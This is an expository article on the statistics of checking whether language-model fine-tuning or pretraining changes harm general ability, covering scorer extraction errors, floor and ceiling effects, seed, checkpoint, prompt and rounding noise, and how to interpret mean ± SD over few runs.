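Both standards were in use in 2026. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) uses OlmoBaseEval to compare ten open models, and *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) uses the OLMES software for nine benchmarks, some of which require written answers. A standard set-up makes results easier to repeat, but its scores can still be insensitive to a loss of ability. For a coding test, *Native Reasoning Models* uses pass@10, which counts a problem as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds. If the chance of success on each attempt fell from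 50% to 30%, a user who gets one attempt would see a 20-point drop, but pass@10 would fall only from 99.9% to 97.2%.

### When the scorer cannot find the answer

Strong models now usually answer multiple-choice questions in writing, often after some reasoning, and a script searches the output for the letter of the final answer. A change in output format can therefore look like lost ability, as it did in the *CRMA* experiment on school mathematics.

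Extraction errors can also hide a loss. Suppose the starting model answers 80 questions correctly, but the script can read only 90% of its outputs, which gives a score of 72. After training on a task with strictly formatted answers, the model answers only 75 correctly, but the script can read all of them. The published score would rise by three points even though the model answers five fewer questions correctly.

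Reporting the share of unreadable outputs for each arm catches many such cases, but not a script that picks up the wrong part of the output, as the *CRMA* scorer did. Scoring the same questions by likelihood avoids extraction but also skips the model's reasoning. Reading a few dozen outputs from each arm by hand is slow but probably the most informative check, especially on questions where the two arms scored differently.

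### Floors and ceilings

A test cannot register the loss of an ability that the model never had. If a model knows a share c of the answers to a four-option test and guesses the rest, its expected score is

c + (1 − c) / 4

*OPEN-1B* (2026) gives an MMLU score of 26.9% for OLMo 2 1B, a model with about a billion weights. By this formula, the model answers 2.5% of the questions without guessing. A change that left it guessing on every question would lower the score by only 1.9 points, to chance level. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version with up to ten options, the model scored 11.1%, which is also close to chance.

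The answer format partly explains the near-chance MMLU score. To save computing time, the OPEN-1B developers ran MMLU only in the format where the model picks an answer letter. Gu and colleagues got 33.4% from an older OLMo model of the same size in the cloze format, so changing the format can probably raise a small model's score above chance. They also got 51.3% from that model on BoolQ, which is well below the 62% a model would get by always answering "yes", though close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

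The score that a model with no ability would get is not always obvious, so it is worth measuring. In an early round of their protein work, Liu and colleagues reported a score of 0.168, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, as evidence of ability, but they later found that random tokens scored 0.185.

Questions can also be so easy that a weakened model still gets them right. In a common statistical model of testing, the chance of a correct answer is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d)), where a is the model's ability and d is the question's difficulty. Suppose a specialised change lowers ability by 0.5. On questions where ability and difficulty were equal, the score drops from 50% to 38%. On questions where ability exceeded difficulty by 4, it drops from 98.2% to 97.1%, and few checks are precise enough to confirm such a small drop. Errors in the answer key may also cap the score slightly below 100%.

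The results in *Olmo 3* show which tests still separate open models with seven to nine billion weights.

| Test | Form of answer | Lowest of 12 models | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | options | 87.7 | 97.5 |
| SQuAD | written | 86.0 | 93.5 |
| SciQ (science) | options | 88.4 | 96.1 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | written | 67.0 | 76.3 |
| DROP | options | 44.8 | 78.3 |
| DROP | written | 37.1 | 73.0 |
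| MMLU, science and technology | options | 43.1 | 76.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | options | 20.8 | 50.3 |

Ten of the twelve models score above 94 on SQuAD with options, which leaves little room to detect improvement. Scores on DROP, MMLU and MMLU-Pro still have room to rise or fall. Fewer tests are suitable for larger models. Llama3-70B, released in 2024, already scored 97.7% on the easier ARC questions and 93.4% on OpenBookQA, another science test, so these would be poor choices for checking a frontier model in late 2026. The nine-billion-weight model in the protein study scored 77% on a sample of MMLU-Pro with written reasoning, which suggests that MMLU-Pro will not stay useful for long either.

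A benchmark needs a wide spread of scores between models, but that alone doesn't make it suitable for a no-harm check. Two arms of the same recipe are usually much more alike than Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, so a benchmark can rank Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 reliably and still be too noisy to compare the arms. *Signal and Noise* (2025), which covers 30 benchmarks and 375 models, finds that the ratio of spread to noise is a good predictor of which benchmarks give reliable decisions in small experiments.

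### Can loss stand in for task scores?

Some researchers prefer cross-entropy because it doesn't require the model to format an answer correctly and can detect changes in a small model that can't yet answer questions.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, used validation loss, the cross-entropy on text kept out of training, as their main measure. They treated task scores as secondary because these are noisy for models as small as theirs, which had 150 million weights. They trained the models for many passes over the same 75 million tokens of web text. Some arms used altered training examples, for instance with random words swapped in or the text reversed. Validation loss was 4.000 with ordinary training and 3.792 with the best combination, equivalent to perplexities of about 55 and 44.

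All seven altered arms beat the ordinary one on the average of five tasks, by 0.2 to 2.3 points, and Chen and colleagues concluded that lower loss does bring better task performance overall. The evidence for this is thin. The ordinary arm scored at or near chance on every task, with 25.1 and 24.9 on the two four-option tests and 56.0, 48.7 and 50.0 on the three two-option tests. The arm with the highest average ranked only fourth on validation loss, and most of its 2.3-point lead came from ten more correct answers on COPA, a 100-question test of cause and effect.

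The choice of tasks also favoured the conclusion. Chen and colleagues dropped tests that gave no usable signal, such as LAMBADA, where every model scored 0%, and BoolQ, where every model settled on the more common answer. But they say they kept the five tasks partly because the scores were in a plausible order relative to validation loss. Tasks chosen partly for agreeing with validation loss cannot provide independent evidence that the loss predicts task scores. The experiment does support the narrower point that, at this size, validation loss can separate arms that the task scores can't.

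Liu and colleagues came to nearly the opposite view. A protein is a chain of units called residues, and a structure tokenizer turns its folded shape into a string with one token per residue. The team tested eight tokenizers. For each, they added its tokens to the vocabulary of a language model with nine billion weights, then trained the model on two billion tokens of protein tasks and general text. They kept everything else the same.

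Seven of the resulting models answered 350 MMLU-Pro questions, fixed in advance, as a check for damage to general ability. The starting model got 271 right (0.7743). Adding the new vocabulary without training changed none of the results. After training, every model scored lower.

| Tokenizer | Correct out of 350 | Change in points | Average length of reasoning, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 271 | – | 661 |
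| ESM3 | 267 | −1.1 | 360 |
| DPLM-2 | 265 | −1.7 | 371 |
| GCP-VQVAE | 261 | −2.9 | 379 |
| FoldToken4, larger version | 258 | −3.7 | 373 |
| FoldToken4, smaller version | 258 | −3.7 | 359 |
| AminoAseed | 258 | −3.7 | 331 |
| ProFiT | 254 | −4.9 | 370 |

Answer-extraction errors do not seem to explain the falls, because each model had at most three answers that the script could not read. The largest change was in reasoning length, which fell by 43% to 50% in every arm. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the shared training recipe, because the choice of tokenizer made no clear difference. But all seven arms also used protein data, so separating the effect of the recipe from that of the data would require another arm trained only on text.

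The seven models' final losses on general text ranged from 2.1663 to 2.1695, a spread of about 0.003. But the MMLU-Pro scores of the best and worst models differed by 3.7 points. Liu and colleagues conclude that anyone relying on the training loss would have judged all seven models equally safe.

That may have been the right judgement. The gap of 3.7 points is 13 questions. An exact McNemar test, which uses only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, gives p = 0.079 for ESM3 against ProFiT. This implies that the two models differed on about 47 questions, with ESM3 right on 30 and ProFiT on 17. If they were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 8% of the time. This pair also has the largest gap of the 21 possible pairs, and chance is more likely to produce a gap that large somewhere among 21 pairs than in a single pair. However, models that wrote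 better protein structures also tended to keep more of their MMLU-Pro score (a correlation of 0.825, p = 0.026), which is evidence against that judgement. Because they had only seven models, Liu and colleagues treat this correlation as an observation that needs a larger test.

The gap between the arms is therefore unproved, so it is not evidence that the loss missed a real difference between them. The halving of reasoning length is stronger evidence against relying on loss, because it is large and appears in every arm. But the published losses only compare the trained models with one another, so they could not reveal a change that all seven share. Checking for one would require the starting model's loss on the same text. Even that comparison might well show nothing, since a model can predict general text as well as before and still write shorter arguments when it answers an exam question.

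The two studies also measured different things. Chen and colleagues used text kept out of training, while Liu and colleagues used the loss on general text from the training mixture. That loss measures how well the model fits the mixture, and it can stay low while other abilities decay. The result from Liu and colleagues is a good reason not to use training loss to check for harm, but it has little bearing on validation loss.

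For a small model near the floor on most tasks, validation loss is probably the best measure, and a rise in it is evidence of harm that task scores would miss. For a larger model that people use to answer questions, an unchanged loss is only weak evidence that the training did no harm. Loss is measured with the correct preceding text supplied, and the harm may lie in how the model writes without it. A more decisive experiment would be to test the protein models on all 12,032 MMLU-Pro questions, which would cut the standard error of each score from about 2.3 points to 0.4, and to measure the loss of every model, including the starting model, on unseen general text and unseen examples of worked reasoning. If the 3.7-point gap remained while both losses stayed level, the case against relying on loss would be much stronger.

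## How much do scores move when the training method stays the same?

Two models trained by exactly the same method usually get different scores, and one model can get different scores when it is tested twice in slightly different ways. This variation comes from the random choices in training, the point at which training stops, the questions in the test, the form of the prompt, and rounding in the computer's arithmetic. A no-harm check can only detect a loss that stands out from this variation.

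### The sample of test questions

A test contains only some of the questions its writers could have asked. A model that would answer half of all such questions correctly will get slightly more or less than half of any particular set right. If the true share is p and the test has n independent questions, the standard error (SE) of the score is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

At 50% accuracy, the standard error is about 2.7 percentage points for 350 questions, 1.6 for 1,000 and 0.5 for 10,000. Halving the error takes four times as many questions. The error is smaller when the model is nearly always right or nearly always wrong; at 90% accuracy, it is 40% lower than at 50%.

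The formula applies to one model's score. In a no-harm check, both models answer the same questions, so an unusually hard set lowers both scores and much of the error cancels in the difference between them. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) splits the error into two parts to show how much can cancel. Data noise comes from the choice of questions, and prediction noise comes from the model answering the same question differently across attempts.

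For example, suppose a model has a 90% chance of success on half of the questions and a 10% chance on the rest. Its average is 50%, so p(1 − p) is 0.25. Of this, 0.16 comes from differences in difficulty between questions and 0.09 from luck on each one. If the same questions are hard for the other arm, the 0.16 cancels in the comparison. The 0.09 remains, but asking each question several times and averaging the results shrinks it.

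Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that prediction noise is usually the larger part of the noise that remains once the problems' shared difficulty cancels out. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the gap between two models that score about 50% must reach about 11 points before it would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. That figure ignores the fact that both models attempted the same problems. Comparing them problem by problem lowers the threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4.

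### Seeds in pretraining

Extra questions and repeated answers make one trained model's score more precise, but they don't show what a second training run would have produced. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, measured how much scores vary between runs by training ten models from scratch, each with seven billion weights. The runs used the same 210 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their random initial weights. The last column of the table gives standard errors converted from the paper's 95% intervals for question sampling.

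| Test | Questions | Mean score | SD across seeds | SE from questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 10,042 | 70.1 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| TriviaQA | 11,313 | 42.7 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,165 | 39.7 | 0.80 | 1.40 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 11.9 | 1.11 | 2.03 |
| COPA | 100 | 78.8 | 2.15 | 4.23 |
| MMLU, letter format | 14,042 | 25.9 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| MMLU, cloze format | 14,042 | 37.5 | 0.22 | 0.40 |

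The seed SD is larger than the question error, measured as one standard error, on five of the fourteen tests in Madaan and colleagues' study. They observe that the seed SD is generally well below the 95% interval, but that interval extends about two standard errors to each side, so the comparison makes seeds look less important than they are. The models they tested are weak by current standards, so the exact figures are mainly of historical interest.

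van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, varied both the initial weights and the order of the data. They compared ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights. Accuracy was mostly similar within each size, although the runs often disagreed on individual questions. Two of the ten largest models were clear outliers, and both had sudden spikes in their loss during training. Someone who trains three models could easily miss such a failure and underestimate the noise, or get one in a single arm and mistake it for an effect of the training change.

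### Three runs of a Greek reasoning model

Seeds can matter much more in fine-tuning. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) wanted models to write their reasoning in Greek when a user asks a question in Greek. Their main model was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 4 billion of its 36 billion weights for each token. They trained it on about 60,000 Greek problems with worked reasoning, using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones.

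Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that their fine-tuned models at first did no better than the starting model on a Greek reasoning test of 1,000 questions on mathematics, common sense and logic. They built five more training sets to fix this, without success. They then trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, which set the initial values of the added weights and the order of the examples. The models always chose the most probable next token, so there was no randomness in how they answered.

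| Seed | Overall score | Logic score | Answers without the requested final line | Greek share of letters in the reasoning | Words of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% | 1.00 | 132 |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% | 1.00 | 148 |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% | 1.00 | 152 |

The overall scores have a standard deviation of 4.4 points and a range of 7.7. That range is larger than every effect of data or training recipe that Kirouane and Petrocheilos had measured. In one of those experiments, a model trained on the 15,607 examples with the best-structured reasoning scored only 0.5 points higher than one trained on the same number of random examples. By their calculation, they would need about 11 runs per arm to detect a 6.3-point difference reliably and about 40 for a 3.2-point difference.

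Almost all of the swing came from logic. If the overall score is a plain average of the three subjects, the other two averaged 86.2, 85.3 and 87.6, an SD of only 1.2 points. The logic score averages the success rates on statements that are true, false or impossible to decide. In one pair of runs, changing the seed cut success on the true statements from 84.7% to 17.3% because the model had started to call them undecidable. A drop that large lowers the logic score by about 22 points and the overall score by more than 7.

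The SD of 4.4 is also rough, since with only three runs the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7. It comes from a single mixture-of-experts model trained with LoRA. Kirouane and Petrocheilos suspect such models may be unusually sensitive to the seed, because it can affect which parts of the network are trained, but they did not test an ordinary model for comparison.

The language and length of the reasoning hardly changed between seeds. Length is the better evidence of stability, because the Greek share could not have gone any higher. The starting model wrote a median of 1,010 words of reasoning, and one of the fine-tuned models wrote 150. That drop is far larger than the 20-word range between seeds, so a single run is enough to show that fine-tuning shortened the reasoning. Other habits were less stable, including how often answers left out the requested final line.

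One effect on accuracy persisted over many runs. Six models trained only on reasoning examples averaged 73.6, while nine that had a second phase of training with ordinary conversations averaged 66.7. This 6.9-point gap is smaller than the range between seeds, but randomly assigning the fifteen scores to the two groups would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand times. However, the groups also used different mixtures of training sets, which could explain some of the gap. When the training sets matched, the reasoning-only models still scored higher, but there were too few runs for this comparison to be convincing.

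Noise this large makes harm easy to overlook. The Qwen model that Kirouane and Petrocheilos released after fine-tuning scored 73.7 on their full set of 5,156 questions, against 80.6 for the starting model. They don't attribute the 6.9-point drop to the recipe because it lies within the range between seeds. That is fair, but the recipe may still be harmful, since all four models they released after this kind of fine-tuning scored below their starting models in all three subjects. If each model had been equally likely to rise or fall, all four would have fallen about one time in sixteen. Part of the loss comes from answers that lack the final line. Among answers that include it, Qwen's deficit in mathematics shrinks from 9.6 points to 0.2.

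### Other fine-tuning runs

Most other recent measurements are smaller. In *PARETORSI-GYM*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents choose training data for small models over five rounds, and repeated most set-ups with three training seeds. They give fifteen distinct standard deviations (SDs) for Qwen3-4B-Base. Ten are between 1 and 3 points, and the median is 1.7. The two largest are 5.6 points in mathematics and 6.9 in coding. In the coding case, the average fell from 65.0 to 63.9, a drop too small relative to the SD to show whether the training did any harm. Some of the variation may come from agents choosing different data in each repetition, in which case these figures overstate the effect of the seed alone.

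*HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) shows how one seed can create a false trend. The team fine-tuned a model with seven billion weights on four training sets of increasing size. With the original seed, the score (lower is better) improved from 0.049 to 0.035, a difference of 14 test items in 1,000. For one step between sizes, the usual interval for question sampling even excluded zero. When the team repeated all four sizes with three new seeds, the averages were between 0.0397 and 0.0407, a difference of one item. An interval for question sampling covers only the noise from the test questions, so it can make a lucky training run look like a real effect.

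The spread between runs also depends on what the seed controls. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026) gives SDs of 0.1 to 1.1 points for three runs of a model that handles images and text. The runs saw the data in the same order and differed only in their initial weights, so the paper calls its figures a lower bound. Madaan and colleagues also kept the data order fixed. The Number Token Loss check instead started every run from T5's published weights, so its seeds could change the order of the examples but few if any of the initial weights. This may be one reason its SDs were below half a point.

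More training data can make the seed more or less important. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) studied fairness between groups of speakers in speech models. Seed noise grew by 37% between 100 and 460 hours of training speech, and going through the 460 hours three times increased it further. With 460 hours, the seed affected the results more than the degree of compression did in 23 of 30 comparisons, but with 960 hours it did so in only six. A seed SD from short trial runs may therefore be too high or too low for longer ones.

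### The choice of checkpoint

Scores also rise and fall within a single run. Researchers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training and usually test only the last one. *Signal and Noise* reports that ARC-Challenge accuracy had a range of 1.7 points across the last 30 checkpoints of models with a billion weights. If checkpoints vary independently and follow a normal distribution, this corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.4 points.

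That is small, but it can bias a comparison. The best of 30 such checkpoints would score about 0.85 points above the average one. If researchers picked the checkpoint with the best test score for the changed arm but used the last checkpoint for the control arm, they could hide a loss of almost a point. They can avoid this by fixing one selection rule in advance and applying it to both arms.

*Signal and Noise* uses the variation between checkpoints as a substitute for repeated training. To test this, the team trained ten models with different initial weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks that varied a lot between checkpoints also varied a lot between these runs (R² was 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order). Checkpoints can therefore help identify noisy benchmarks before any extra training runs, but the two kinds of noise may differ in size. Averaging the checkpoints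 of one run cannot remove the effect of its seed, because they all share it.

Averaging results over several checkpoints can still help. Wang gives an example with two training runs tested on 500 software-repair tasks. With one checkpoint per run, the runs differed by 1.7 standard errors, which is weak evidence of a real difference. Averaging each task's result over five consecutive checkpoints raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors, which would rarely happen by chance.

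The ratio in the title of *Signal and Noise* compares the spread between models with the variation within one:

signal-to-noise ratio = (largest gap between two models / mean score of all models) / (SD over one model's last checkpoints / mean score of those checkpoints)

For models with a billion weights, the ratio on GSM8K was only 1.2, so the gap between the best and worst of 25 models was barely larger than the SD between checkpoints of a single model. Scoring the correct answers in bits per byte instead raised the ratio to 7.0 on GSM8K and from 10.0 to 31.5 across all 30 benchmarks. For a no-harm check on a small model, changing the score may therefore help more than adding a seed or two.

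### The form of the prompt

Changing the prompt can move a single score more than any other source of noise can. The ten models that Madaan and colleagues trained averaged 25.9% on MMLU in the letter format and 37.5% in the cloze format. However, the choice of prompt distorts a no-harm check only if it shifts the two arms' scores by different amounts.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos compared twelve fine-tuned models with the starting model. All twelve did worse on common-sense questions, with a loss of 3.0 points, and the researchers took this for catastrophic forgetting. When they asked the same 300 questions again but told the models to answer with a single letter, the loss became a gain of 1.7 points. That gain is only five questions, so it may be chance. But the loss appeared only when the models reasoned at length, so it was poor evidence that they had forgotten any common sense.

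The same prompt did not suit logic questions, where it lowered the starting model's score to 29.6%, below the 33% expected from guessing. At that level, the test could not detect a further loss of logical ability. Using several prompts helps show whether a result depends on one of them, but averaging in a prompt that makes the task impossible hides part of any real loss. Both experiments changed the form of the answer, so they probably overstate how much a simple rewording would change scores.

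### Rounding in the arithmetic

A model can give different answers to an identical prompt even when it always picks the most probable token, because rounding errors depend on the order in which a chip adds numbers. BF16, a common 16-bit number format, can store 1 and 1.0078 but nothing in between. If a chip adds 0.0016 and 0.0027 first, it gets 0.0043, and adding 1 gives a result that rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds back to 1, and adding 0.0027 rounds back to 1 again. The order depends on the type and number of chips and on the batch size, which is how many prompts they process together.

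These errors matter when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where "know" leads "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% on one set-up, but "have" leads by 46.65% to 46.64% on another. The two outputs differ from that word on, and a long chain of reasoning may end in a different answer.

Yuan and colleagues tested four models with seven or eight billion weights on twelve combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. On MATH500, which has 500 mathematics problems, the SD of accuracy in BF16 was between 0.8 and 1.6 points. On AIME'24, which has only 30 competition problems, it was just under 2 points for the two ordinary models but 4.6 and 9.2 for the two trained to reason at length. With 32-bit arithmetic, the SDs fell to at most 0.23 on MATH500 and to practically zero on AIME'24. They therefore recommend 32-bit calculations,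 and offer software that still stores the weights in 16 bits to save memory.

Keeping the hardware and software fixed makes a score repeatable. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos regenerated 5,156 answers on an unchanged set-up, every one was identical. Rounding noise can still affect a comparison between arms, however, because the arms have different weights and so their near-ties occur in different places. The same set-up may therefore raise one arm's score by chance without raising the other's.

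Users of an online model service usually can't fix the batch size, because the service processes their prompts together with other people's. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites experiments in which accuracy differed by ten points or more between repeated runs, even with random token choice switched off. Specialised code can make the outputs identical, but it has drawbacks.

Many tests of reasoning models sample answers randomly, which adds more prediction noise. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models with 20 seeds each and reported standard deviations (SDs) of 5 to 15 points, with the largest on tests of 30 and 40 problems. The 15-point figure is probably the range between the highest and lowest scores, because independent answers to 30 problems cannot have a true SD above 9.1 points. Averaging several answers per problem reduces both this noise and rounding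 noise.

### Sizes and remedies

The table gives typical sizes in percentage points. The rows should not be added together, because when researchers test each run only once, the SD across seeds already includes some noise from checkpoints and rounding.

| Source | Typical size | What averages it out |
|---|---|---|
| Sample of test questions | SE of 2.7 for 350 questions, 1.6 for 1,000 and 0.5 for 10,000, at a score of 50%; often less for a difference between arms | More questions |
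| Seed in pretraining | SD of 0.2 to 0.9 on tests with over 1,000 questions, 1 to 2 on tests with 100 to 164 | More seeds |
| Seed in fine-tuning | SD mostly 1 to 3, sometimes 4 to 7 | More seeds |
| Choice of checkpoint | SD of about 0.4 on ARC-Challenge | More checkpoints from each run |
| Form of the prompt | About 12 on a single score and 5 on a difference between arms, when the answer format changes | More prompts, if the models can do the task with each |
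| Rounding in 16-bit arithmetic | SD of about 1 on 500 problems, 2 to 9 on 30 | More questions or more answers to each; 32-bit arithmetic nearly removes it |

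## What do the mean and spread over a few seeds show?

Papers usually report repeated training runs as a mean and a second number, such as 61.7 ± 1.6. With only three runs, the true average can easily differ from the mean by more than the second number.

### What the number after ± can mean

If three runs score 54, 55 and 56, a paper could correctly report them in three ways:

| Reported as | Number after ± | What it describes |
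|---|---|---|
| 55 ± 1.0 | Standard deviation (SD) | How far single runs typically lie from their mean |
| 55 ± 0.6 | Standard error (SE), the SD divided by √3 | How uncertain the mean is |
| 55 ± 2.5 | Half the width of a 95% confidence interval | A range that contains the true average in 95% of such experiments |

A reader who mistakes the SE for an SD will think the runs were more alike than they were. The SD also has two versions. The usual one divides the sum of squared deviations by the number of runs minus one. By default, the software library NumPy divides by the number of runs instead, which makes an SD from three runs 18% smaller.

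The meaning of a spread also depends on what varied between the results. *Loop Dropout* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the SD over three training runs. *Reasoning with Continuous Latent Diffusion* (2026) gives the SD over repeated answers from one trained model, which leaves out all variation between training runs. In *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026), most of the ± figures are SDs over checkpoints of a single run.

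### An interval from three runs

For k runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true average is

mean ± t × SD / √k

The multiplier t falls as the number of runs grows, from 12.7 for two runs to 4.30 for three, 2.78 for five and 1.96 for a very large number. It is larger for few runs because their SD is unreliable, as it was for the Greek reasoning model. In general, according to *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026), the true SD could plausibly be anywhere from 0.52 to 6.3 times the SD of three runs. When three runs give similar results by chance, the mean looks far more certain than it is, and the larger multiplier allows for this.

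With three runs, the range "mean ± 1.96 SE" contains the true average only 81% of the time, not 95%. The range "mean ± SD" contains it 77% of the time, and "mean ± SE" 58%. A correct 95% interval extends about 2.5 SDs to either side of the mean. If two more runs left the SD unchanged, that distance would halve to 1.24 SDs.

### The same training run at different steps

In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base, a model with 14 billion weights, on 20,480 mathematics problems with long worked reasoning. They ran the training with three seeds and tested each run at eight points. Two of their tests, MMLU-Pro and IFEval, are useful checks for harm outside mathematics. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit.

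The starting model scored 64.2 on IFEval and 61.8 on MMLU-Pro. The table gives the mean and SD at each step, followed by the change from the starting model and its 95% interval, calculated with the formula above.

| Step | IFEval | Change | MMLU-Pro | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59.4 ± 2.6 | −4.8 (−11.3 to +1.7) | 61.1 ± 1.3 | −0.7 (−3.9 to +2.5) |
| 20 | 35.6 ± 0.5 | −28.6 (−29.8 to −27.4) | 40.8 ± 3.6 | −21.0 (−29.9 to −12.1) |
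| 40 | 45.4 ± 2.2 | −18.8 (−24.3 to −13.3) | 69.5 ± 1.3 | +7.7 (+4.5 to +10.9) |
| 80 | 58.2 ± 2.3 | −6.0 (−11.7 to −0.3) | 71.5 ± 0.3 | +9.7 (+9.0 to +10.4) |
| 160 | 61.7 ± 1.6 | −2.5 (−6.5 to +1.5) | 72.8 ± 0.4 | +11.0 (+10.0 to +12.0) |
| 320 | 65.9 ± 2.5 | +1.7 (−4.5 to +7.9) | 73.6 ± 0.2 | +11.8 (+11.3 to +12.3) |
| 480 | 69.6 ± 1.6 | +5.4 (+1.4 to +9.4) | 74.8 ± 0.4 | +13.0 (+12.0 to +14.0) |
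| 640 | 68.4 ± 0.7 | +4.2 (+2.5 to +5.9) | 74.2 ± 0.2 | +12.4 (+11.9 to +12.9) |

At step 20, both scores had clearly collapsed. By step 160, MMLU-Pro was well above the starting model, but the IFEval result was inconclusive because its interval included both zero and a substantial loss of six points. By step 640, IFEval had improved too. Three runs are therefore enough to detect a change of 20 points and sometimes one of four, but a researcher who tested only at step 160 could not have claimed that training left IFEval performance unharmed.

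The answers grew much longer as the scores collapsed. MMLU-Pro answers averaged 900 tokens in the starting model and 27,300 at step 20, close to the limit of 32,768, so some of the lost points probably come from answers that were cut off. Ren and colleagues found that models at this stage often kept exploring unproductive paths. The answers shortened again as the scores recovered.

A short experiment can therefore mislead us about longer training. When Ren and colleagues trained the same model for one pass through the data (80 steps), it scored 54.3 on IFEval, 9.9 points below the starting model. That loss is real if training stops there, but it doesn't show what the full training would do.

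The intervals assume that the three runs are independent draws from a roughly normal distribution, which three results cannot confirm. They also treat the starting model's score as exact, although Ren and colleagues evaluated that model only once, with randomly sampled answers. If its true IFEval score were 63.2, all eight IFEval changes would rise by one point. Their paper gives this model's score on GPQA-Diamond, a test of 198 graduate-level science questions, as 41.8 in one place and 44.1 in another, and does not explain the difference. An error of that size would matter for the smaller changes in the table.

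Nine tests at eight steps give 72 changes, so three or four of the 95% intervals would be expected to exclude zero even if none of the changes were real. The IFEval loss at step 80, whose interval ends at −0.3, would be weak evidence on its own. It is more convincing because it fits a steady recovery from a much larger loss.

### Comparing two arms

The Qwen3 figures compare trained models with their starting model. When a check compares two arms, both means are uncertain, and the SE of the difference combines the two:

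SE of the difference = √(SD₁² / k₁ + SD₂² / k₂)

Suppose each arm has three runs with an SD of 0.5 points, and the changed arm scores 0.2 points lower on average. The SE of the difference is 0.41. For a 95% interval, the SE is multiplied by 2.78, which is less than the multiplier for three runs because all six runs together give a better estimate of the spread. The interval for the change runs from −1.3 to +0.9 points. The observed loss is less than half an SD, but the true loss could be more than six times as large as the observed one.

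If the SDs of the two arms differ, Welch's t-test adjusts the multiplier, which can rise to 4.30. One real example is Loop Dropout, a change to fine-tuning for models that pass text through the same layers several times. Zhu and colleagues designed it mainly to improve mathematics, but they also tuned a model to follow instructions, with and without the change, using three seeds per arm.

| Test | Without Loop Dropout | With Loop Dropout | Change | 95% interval (Welch) |
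|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 68.64 ± 0.40 | 68.91 ± 0.13 | +0.27 | −0.6 to +1.2 |
| IFEval | 46.33 ± 1.26 | 46.46 ± 1.02 | +0.13 | −2.5 to +2.8 |

The ± ranges overlap on both tests and are almost the same on IFEval. However, the IFEval results are consistent with a loss of up to 2.5 points, so they don't show that the arms are equal. The MMLU results rule out a loss of more than about 0.6 points, which is much better evidence of no harm. Checking for overlap misses this difference, and noisier runs make overlap more likely because their ranges are wider.

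Ranges of one SD either side of the mean can overlap even when there is a clear difference. If two arms with 40 runs each average 54 and 55 and both have an SD of 2, the ranges are 52 to 56 and 53 to 57. But the SE of the difference is only 0.45, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.1 to 1.9. With three runs per arm, the ranges can fail to overlap without establishing a difference. If the SDs are equal, the ranges stop overlapping when the means are 2.0 SDs apart, but the means must be about 2.3 SDs apart before the 95% interval excludes zero.

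The same calculation applies to the ± 0.00 in the Number Token Loss check. If the SDs were as large as they could be and still round to 0.00, the interval for the difference would extend about 0.011 to either side.

### Paired seeds

Researchers can sometimes remove part of the noise by giving both arms the same initial weights and the same order of training data within each seed. They then calculate the difference between the arms for each seed and base the interval on those differences, which removes any seed effect that shifts both scores equally.

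Yamaguchi and colleagues used three seeds to test pre-pretraining, a short warm-up on artificial sequences before ordinary training on text. Their sequences were strings of brackets in which each closing bracket matches an earlier opening one. They trained models with three billion weights on 21 billion tokens, with and without the warm-up. For each seed, both models started from the same random weights. Without the warm-up, the models' average scores on ten tests were 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5. The warm-up raised these scores by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points.

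The gains have a mean of 1.83 and an SD of 0.12, so the 95% interval runs from +1.5 to +2.1. Treating the same six scores as unpaired would give about +1.3 to +2.3. Pairing nearly halved the interval's width because the seed with the lowest score in one arm also had the lowest in the other.

Results on individual tests are less consistent than the average. On the reading test RACE, the changes were −0.6, −0.4 and +0.6. Their interval runs from −1.7 to +1.5, so these runs would not support a claim that the warm-up leaves reading comprehension unharmed. On BLiMP, a test of grammar, the changes were −0.3, +0.1 and +0.9, with an interval about as wide.

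How much pairing helps depends on the correlation ρ between the arms' scores across seeds. If both arms have the same SD, the formula is

SE of the paired difference = SD × √(2(1 − ρ) / k)

Pairing seeds cuts the standard error by about two-thirds when the correlation between paired results is 0.9, makes no difference when it is zero, and increases the standard error when it is negative. Udit Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, found correlations of 0.68 to 0.99 in simulations of an economy with learned tax policies, using 22 seeds.

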